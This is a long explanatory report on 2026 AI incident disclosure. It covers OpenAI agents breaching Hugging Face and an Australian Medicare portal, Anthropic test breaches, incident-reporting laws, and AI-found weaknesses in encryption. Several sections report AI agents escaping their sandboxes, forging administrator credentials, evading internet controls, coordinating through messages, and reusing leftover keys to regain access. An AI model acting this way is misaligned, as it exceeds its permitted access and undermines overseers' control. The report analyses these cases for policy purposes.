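Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made commitments about outside checks under the voluntary White House Accord. They later set dates at a meeting with officials, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

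These deadlines apply to companies rather than individual models, so a company could release a model on 30 December without an auditor, or in February while the auditor was still reading documents. OpenAI says its embedded evaluations also support its commitments under the accord. They plausibly support the promise of independent assessments, but none of the four projects is a general audit of OpenAI's controls.

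Illinois and California have also turned to auditing, Illinois with SB 315, which concerns audits of developers, and California with a registry of auditors. Neither appears to make a release wait for an auditor's approval. Being listed in the registry can show that an auditor meets its conditions, but it isn't a judgement on any model. Releases would also tend to outpace periodic audits. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between April and November 2026, so a yearly audit could easily examine a model that the company had already replaced three times.

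The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate serious risks. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers that refuse. Developers don't have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model in Europe. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can impose a fine if the developer refuses. For an open-weight model, these measures would come too late.

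## Who is told when an AI agent breaks into a system?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. If the computers' owner doesn't notice the break-in, only the developer can tell them. The main AI laws require developers to report some serious incidents to a government office, but none requires a report to the victim.

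### What happened, and who heard when

The Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The dates for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic case in July 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A dash means these sources give no date.

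| Case (2026) | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | By 24 September |
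| Anthropic and three organisations | Tests dating back to April | — | — | — | 30 July |
| Google | Test in May | — | — | — | September |

Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, is a government agency, so a single email counts as notice to both the victim and a government.

Anthropic's breaches happened in misconfigured tests and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. According to ITPro, several developers identified Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, as the source of such misconfigurations in statements about their incidents. When an outside firm sets up the test, it may be the first to learn that something went wrong, and the victim then depends on both that firm and the developer to pass on the news.

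In both the Anthropic and Google cases, at least about three months passed between the earliest test and publication, though the victims may have heard sooner.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. During a hacking test with their usual safeguards switched off, OpenAI's agents searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. In its August report, METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages during the test, about 700 of which joined the attack. By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and copied four private code repositories.

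Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

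OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after a monitoring alert the day before led its staff to files that its agents had left on another company's service. Some of those files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies pieced together the answer within a day of comparing notes.

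For the week between the attack and that conversation, Hugging Face had to assume that an unknown and possibly hostile attacker had its credentials and code. The delay hurt OpenAI too. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found signing keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems.

The more expensive delay came before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on, and OpenAI's report dates them:

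- In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were probing the research network during the hacking test. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI took it offline.
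- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the public internet the next day.

On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw OpenAI's agents had used. That took one day, presumably because coordinated disclosure gave OpenAI's engineers a routine to follow. They had no routine for dealing with an agent that misbehaves. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp at the time how significant the messages between agents were, and it accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

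A warning in May could also have helped Hugging Face. Agents in unrelated training runs had found credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and used them to create files and small applications on its site. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, and it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it in May. But a warning might have prompted Hugging Face to search for exposed credentials and cancel them, and the July attackers started with 14 exposed credentials.

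### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the Medicare agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

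Nobody noticed for almost two months. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching billions of past training and test runs for similar incidents, and its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September at 2.42am Canberra time, 83 days after the breach. (The count is 84 if it starts from 18 June, the date OpenAI uses.)

The email went to an inbox where the public can report security problems. The agency's security team saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear until nine days after the email.

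So the breach went undiscovered for up to 54 days, OpenAI then waited at least 29 days, and the news took another nine days to get through the government. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the 29 days. It would not have made OpenAI search its records sooner. With a 15-day deadline starting on 12 August, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have arrived by 15 August.

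Since the exposed data were statistics, the harm to patients was probably small. The larger problem was that the portal still had the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after an AI agent had shown it could be breached. Anyone else who found the flaw during that time could have used it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

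The delay also damaged trust. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) described officials as furious. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

### Why did OpenAI wait?

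Kwon apologised at the hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. He added that the company had learned its lesson, and that it is better to tell people something even with partial information.

Uncertainty is a good excuse in the Hugging Face case, at least for the days after the attack, because OpenAI didn't know that its agents were involved until 20 July and told the victim that day. But it is a poor excuse in the Medicare case. Services Australia needed to know that there was a way into the portal, regardless of why the agent had got in, and OpenAI could have told it that in August.

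Early warnings can waste recipients' time. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. If it sent a warning about every suspicious record before checking it, many of those organisations would investigate false alarms. But a developer can send a short notice once it has good reason to think an agent got in, and follow up with details later.

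Another reason for waiting is to contain the agents before giving a warning. This can justify a delay of hours if they are still active, but OpenAI did both at once on 20 July, shutting down its agents' access while it talked to Hugging Face. Containment is a better reason to delay publication, which can alert other attackers, than to delay a private warning.

Lawyers can also delay disclosure, since anything a company admits early may be used in a lawsuit. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI hired outside counsel and retained outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist the lawyers. But Kwon attributed the Medicare delay to the missing facts, and OpenAI hasn't blamed legal advice for it.

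OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August and promised a new procedure that would settle, among other things, who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate". By then OpenAI had known about Medicare for at least two weeks, and it took another two weeks to send the email. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon has since promised that the company will notify those affected immediately and keep them updated. The company is also extending its review back to November 2025, so it may have more old incidents to report.

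Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would notify Australian authorities within days if it found such a case. It had looked and found none involving Australian government systems.

### What the laws require

Three sets of rules deal specifically with incidents involving the most capable models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it covers none of the cases above. The EU's AI Act imposes a general duty to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adds deadlines.

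| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Closely follows California's definition | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
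| Who must hear | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How soon | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for most other harm |

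The code's deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved. Only a first report is due by the deadline. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can therefore meet the deadline before it knows everything, so most of Kwon's reason for waiting doesn't apply.

The EU and Chinese rules on reporting software flaws are separate, and would leave JFrog, not OpenAI, to report the flaw in JFrog's server software.

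### Did SB 53 require a report on Hugging Face?

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI hasn't published how many it used to train its research model, but describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the law probably covers it. The attack must also fit one of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the table.

Two of them require a death or an injury, and there is no sign of either. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" doesn't fit, because the legal term covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The copying of four code repositories is serious for Hugging Face, but nobody has estimated the loss at anywhere near $1 billion.

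A developer also has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials and got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. The test was supposed to provoke hacking, but only inside a sealed environment, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply.

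The other two conditions are harder to judge. A forged credential gets past a computer's checks, but a court might not count that as deceiving the company that owns the computer. On catastrophic risk, the law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". But an attack that does limited damage doesn't necessarily show that a catastrophic one has become more likely.

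OpenAI was therefore arguably, but not clearly, required to file a report. If it was, it had until 4 August, 15 days after it traced the attack to its agents. California keeps these reports out of its public records, so outsiders can't easily check whether a company filed one.

One could also argue that the 15 days began on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over its internal server. The deadline would still have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack began. But the report would have gone to a state office, before anyone knew that Hugging Face would be the target. An official who understood the report might have asked OpenAI to keep its tests switched off, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to order that.

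The answer would be clearer under the EU code, which explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five-day reporting period began on 20 July, a report would have been due by 25 July. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, which may cover the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol had been on general sale since 9 July, so the case for reporting Sol's part of the attack is stronger.

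### Nobody has to tell the victim

None of these laws lists Hugging Face or Services Australia as a recipient. If the Medicare breach had counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, OpenAI could have met its duty by telling an office in California, and that office would not have had to pass the report on to the Australian government.

Older data breach laws don't fill this gap. They generally require the organisation that held the data to tell regulators and the people whose data leaked. Lawmakers had little reason to require notice from the intruder, who was usually a criminal trying not to get caught. But when the intruder is a developer's agent, the developer has records of what it did and may be the only party that knows about the break-in.

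In most cases the developer should tell the victim first, because the victim can fix the weakness. Manion put software makers first for the same reason. The developer can notify a government on the same day. Reporting to a government first can make sense if the developer can't identify the victim, or if many organisations have the same weakness.

On 10 November, Australia's government proposed standards that would require frontier AI companies to report incidents promptly to a new AI safety regulator. A parliamentary committee then recommended clear deadlines. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising companies based on what they must disclose about possible unauthorised activity, although regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they find. This should make companies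 less afraid to report before they know all the facts, but a company might report something bad mainly to make it harder to punish. None of this is law yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how safely it tested them, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has tested these allegations yet.

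He also alleges that OpenAI withheld information from his office. He says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. He says it responded to subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The figure of more than 80 is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it has informed 100 or more organisations, because one escape can affect several.

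Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and fix the problem, which included publishing technical and independent reports. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also carried his statement, in which he said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

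Bonta and OpenAI give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. Bonta writes that OpenAI itself claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and it approached Hugging Face the next day with the credentials it had found. OpenAI's account is more detailed, but it also includes Hugging Face's public announcement three days before the alarm and earlier signs that OpenAI had failed to follow up on.

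Bonta's office can enforce SB 53, but the caption of the complaint cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead. Bonta may still rely on SB 53 later in the case, because California's unfair-competition law covers any unlawful business practice. Under the older laws, he doesn't need to prove that anyone died or that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident, and he avoids SB 53's penalty limit of $1 million per violation.

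## Who was warned about the weaknesses AI found in encryption?

The US government learned of these weaknesses before the public did. The most serious ones affect encryption that people use today. OpenAI and Anthropic reported them to the government, at least one other company got a briefing, and everyone else got a warning that didn't explain what was wrong.

### Why mathematical weaknesses are harder to fix

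When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site sends it one number, the public key, and keeps a related number, the private key, secret. Anyone who could calculate the private key from the public key could impersonate the bank. Encryption is safe as long as that calculation would take too long to be practical. RSA, one of the most common methods, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most web connections, messaging apps and cryptocurrency wallets, relies on a different mathematical problem.

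Mythos Preview found a flaw in a single library, wolfSSL, and a patch fixed it. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption gives attackers a faster way to calculate the private key, so even software without bugs is vulnerable. No company can fix such a weakness alone, because both ends of a connection have to switch to another method. Some cash machines and industrial controllers are decades old and will need new hardware, according to HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*.

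The replacement for RSA and elliptic curves is post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. Future quantum computers could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves much faster than ordinary computers can. NIST finalised the first three post-quantum standards in 2024. The two most relevant here are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program.

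Switching doesn't protect data that someone has already copied. Spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it once they have a way to break it. Suppose a hospital will take *m* years to switch, its records must stay secret for *s* years, and an attack becomes practical in *b* years. Some recorded data will be exposed too early if

*m* + *s* > *b*

If the hospital needs 20 years of secrecy, switches encryption in three years and the attack becomes possible in ten, it will have upgraded seven years before the attack. But once the attack is possible, spies could still read everything they recorded during the first three years. An early warning is therefore useful even if nobody can carry out the attack yet.

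### HAWK

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a further post-quantum standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

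Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It also gave advance copies to the US government and unnamed industry partners. The attack was posted to NIST's public mailing list on the day of publication. The designers withdrew HAWK a day later because the possible repairs would have made it too large or slow to compete, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

This order follows Manion's rule, since only the designers could repair HAWK. Full publication did little harm because no product used HAWK. NIST also publishes its candidates so people will try to break them before anyone depends on them.

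Anthropic published a second attack the same day, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. The attack works on seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and requires more data than anyone could collect. Mythos took about a week to find it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

Anthropic ended its post by asking how researchers should respond if a model found an attack that immediately affected systems in use. It said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

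### The rumours of late November

On 16 November, Anthropic sent several cryptographers results about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The US government also received drafts before publication.

By 25 November, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had written that AI companies almost certainly had undisclosed cryptographic "bombshells". Two days later he wrote that he had specific information about a major theoretical result, which would not put systems in use in imminent danger. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reported that he had also heard rumours of more dangerous breaks. The rumours were mainly about a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said on 28 November that it had seen no specific information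 pointing to an immediate threat, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026).

That weekend, 21 cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. On its website, the group promised a statement without saying what it would be about. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the site with no explanation. After speculation grew, he said the group was independent and his post was not an announcement.

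Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, then said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper and posted a hash of its title, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets someone prove later that they knew a text. But anyone who guesses the text can check the guess against the hash, and by the next morning somebody had found the title.

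### What the lattice papers showed

Anthropic published four papers on the evening of 30 November. The most prominent result is an attack that a large quantum computer could run on some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, at the key sizes in use, the attack takes vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. It would need a number of quantum operations with at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

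The paper matters because scaling these standards up to larger keys in a certain way would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten real keys.

The attack exploits the extra structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. Anthropic's other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower but may give attackers less structure to exploit. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because the older methods need far fewer quantum resources to break. It also suggested combining methods based on different mathematics and building systems that let engineers quickly replace a method that fails.

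### The warnings of 2 December

Two days later, the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of sensitive government and military networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these added to a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a calmer joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

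ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* concluded that the agencies couldn't agree. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the agencies were answering different questions. The joint statement was about whether attackers can break encryption today, while the NSA was also concerned with data adversaries are collecting to read later. If so, both are right, for the reason shown by the formula above.

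In the evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice in a joint statement, printed in full in Tom's Guide's *NSA delivers bombshell warning over ‘significant threat’ to online safety*. In the statement, they urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible but didn't mention any discovery. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and added that he couldn't give all the details yet.

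The Australian Signals Directorate then sent an alert to government bodies, critical infrastructure and large businesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the post-quantum standards were still considered safe and that the NSA's warning concerned other algorithms. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, said people should not worry about their bank accounts.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed that they had made the discoveries. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but did not say which algorithms were affected, how the attacks worked or exactly when they had found them.

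### Two findings with opposite implications

The lattice result concerns the new standards that organisations are adopting, while the undisclosed findings concern older cryptography that they are replacing. Someone who confused the two might delay the switch just when the NSA wanted it to go faster.

Several news stories connected the NSA's warning to the lattice papers. A US official had already told the Wall Street Journal that the warning was about a different discovery, in a story that Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The statement of 5 December confirmed that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

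It is still unconfirmed which older methods are affected. According to HeadTopics' summary of an NBC News report, one person familiar with the matter said the research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break P-256 and Curve25519, two widely used elliptic curves, but did not affect RSA. Prince, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He may have been giving cautious advice about all the cryptography that needs replacing, or NBC's source may have been wrong.

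Some circumstantial evidence points to elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256 on 3 December. However, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA tells operators to remove certain methods but doesn't call them broken, and that national security systems weren't allowed to use them anyway. The NSA could have published the same list without any new discovery. It also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which is somewhat better evidence, at least that officials don't consider RSA the urgent problem.

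### Who knew, and when

The table lists published and undisclosed findings separately. It also includes The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), which identified the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi as one of the people who had a lattice draft before publication.

| Date in 2026 | Finding | Who knew | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | HAWK | Its designers | Anthropic |
| Before 28 July | HAWK | US government, unnamed industry partners | Anthropic |
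| 16 November | Lattices | Several cryptographers in what became CIRG | CIRG |
| Before 30 November | Lattices | US government, Kobeissi, and Hoskinson by his own account | The Block; thezvi |
| 30 November | Lattices | The public | CIRG |
| "Recent months", exact dates withheld | Undisclosed | OpenAI and Anthropic about their own findings, then the US government | OpenAI |
| By the evening of 2 December | Undisclosed | Cloudflare, in unknown detail | Prince's post, quoted by HeadTopics |
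| 2 December | Undisclosed | The public, but only that AI companies had made discoveries | NSA |
| 5 December | Undisclosed | The public, but only which companies had made them | Anthropic |

The other companies that signed the 2 December statement may also have been briefed, but signing it doesn't prove that they were. It is unclear whether Australia and Britain were warned before the NSA's announcement. Britain's confidence that the post-quantum standards were safe suggests that its officials knew something, but they could have inferred that the standards were safe from the NSA's advice to adopt them.

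Outsiders cannot calculate how long the US government had the information before it warned the public, because OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the dates. It could have been weeks or several months.

### What the warnings changed

Companies with inside knowledge moved quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic brought the migration of their systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Cloudflare brought its deadline forward by two years, also to 2027. By comparison, a June executive order gives the most important US federal systems until 2030 to protect key exchange and until 2031 to replace their signatures. The NSA and its British counterpart had not changed their deadlines when HeadTopics compiled its report.

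Cloudflare was already well prepared, so this doesn't prove that the briefings caused the change. The company says 73% of human traffic to its network uses post-quantum encryption, mostly because modern browsers support it. But OpenAI and Anthropic know what the weaknesses are, and their new schedule is probably the best public sign of how seriously to take them.

People without that knowledge had to guess, and experts disagreed. Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, had declared on 29 November that no ordinary computer would break RSA or elliptic curves at real key sizes. The investor Nic Carter first expected developers to abandon lattices. After the NSA's announcement, he wrote that the agency had rejected that reaction by still recommending them, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice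 research* (2026). He could think of two explanations for the warning, one of which was the lattice paper. Tangermann's headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026), made a claim that neither the NSA nor the companies had made. The experts in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

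Investors reacted before anyone had explained the danger. Bitcoin fell 14%, to below $51,000, its lowest price in two years. Shares in Coinbase fell 9.9%, while Cloudflare's rose 13.3%. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to sign transactions, but its curve, secp256k1, is neither of the two that NBC named. Bitcoin holders therefore couldn't tell whether the discovery affected them, even if NBC was right.

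Some companies had private information about a discovery that could move these prices, though there is no public evidence that anyone traded on it. The arrangement was still awkward, because Prince posted that the news was a big deal but couldn't tell the public enough to judge it for themselves.

### The case for withholding the details

With most software flaws, the maker needs the full report to write a patch. Here, a bank can install the existing remedy, ML-KEM, without knowing what is wrong with the method it replaces. Publishing the attack would therefore do little to help most defenders, while attackers could start using or improving it immediately. The usual 90 days before publication would be far too short, since even the companies that found the weaknesses need until 2027.

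If an AI model can find an attack like the one on HAWK for $100,000, a rival who learns only that an attack on a particular algorithm exists may be able to find it too. This is a reason to keep the algorithm's name secret as well as the method of attack.

The lattice drafts also show how hard it is to keep a secret among many people. Anthropic sent them out on 16 November, and within 11 days Aaronson was writing publicly that he had specific information about a coming result. His source is unknown and may not have been a recipient. But Hoskinson later revealed the title. Such leaks could have done real damage if the drafts had described a practical attack on web encryption.

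But the findings probably won't stay secret until the migration is finished. OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries separately and point out that American companies are not the only ones doing this research. Someone could also steal the results, a risk raised in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. These measures may keep the findings secret for months, but some operators need years to migrate.

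### The case for telling cryptographers and other governments sooner

The public warning could have come before the companies and the government agreed on every detail. Advice to switch immediately, starting with data that must stay secret for a long time, reveals almost nothing about the weaknesses, and each week of delay gave spies more traffic to store. The objection is that people tend to ignore an unexplained warning or panic over it, and some experts told CNN that the lack of information before 30 November had caused undue panic.

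A compromise would have been to name the affected algorithms without describing the attack. Organisations that can't move to post-quantum methods yet could then have replaced the weakest algorithms first, for example with larger RSA keys. Attackers would have learned where to look, but they can now make a good guess anyway from the press reports and the NSA's guidance. Defenders can make the same guess, but they can't be sure they should act on it.

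Outside cryptographers could also have checked the findings and might have noticed that an attack is less practical than it looks, or that it extends to related methods, such as Bitcoin's curve. Anthropic's two researchers took nearly a month to check the AES result, and neither was an expert in cryptography. CIRG's published assessment covers only the lattice papers, and it is not publicly known whether its members have seen the other findings.

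After publication, Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought the weeks of secrecy around a harmless result had caused unnecessary panic. That criticism is fair for the lattice papers, which Anthropic could probably have published as soon as experts had checked them. It doesn't apply to an attack on encryption in use, because early publication could expose people who haven't installed a replacement.

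Cryptographers also want to know what the models failed to break. On 20 November, Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, urged AI companies to give academics access to their strongest models and to publish unsuccessful attacks, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. CIRG later asked companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent attacking each. Reports of failed attacks give attackers little help, and frightened organisations could have used them to see which methods still looked strong.

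Outside research may become harder because OpenAI and Anthropic are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. HeadTopics mentions an unconfirmed report that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to small teams coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The new safeguards will slow that research if they can't distinguish legitimate researchers from attackers.

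Other governments have a strong claim to an early warning because they depend on the same algorithms. The NSA has the same conflict of interest here as when it previews models, because an undisclosed weakness could help it spy. There is no public evidence that it has used these findings to do so. Telling allies would reduce any single agency's advantage, but most allies spy too, and each additional recipient could leak the findings.

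Governments could share the warning and the list of affected algorithms while keeping the attack itself within a much smaller group. That would let allies protect their own systems without being told how to break everyone else's, although a capable agency might work out the attack from what was shared.

Unlike Anthropic's policy on software flaws, the statement of 5 December sets no deadline for publishing the attacks. It says only that the companies are consulting the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

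## What rules have been proposed for setting the order?

In 2026, developers and officials mostly decided case by case who went first. Four proposals would set rules in advance. One covers warnings about what a model can do, two cover access to the model, and one covers reports of flaws in AI models themselves.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work among finders, a coordinator and defenders. A finder is anyone who discovers that a model can do something dangerous. Finders can include a developer's employees, government testers and independent researchers. Defenders are those who can respond, including government agencies, AI companies and, for biological risks, firms that make DNA to order. The coordinator, ideally an office in the US government, receives the reports and decides who hears next.

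The coordinator would pass each serious report to a standing group for that type of risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would lead the group on hacking, and the health department would lead the one on biological weapons. The coordinator would handle any risk that fits no agency, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers. Threats that could kill hundreds of people would go to the President and the National Security Council.

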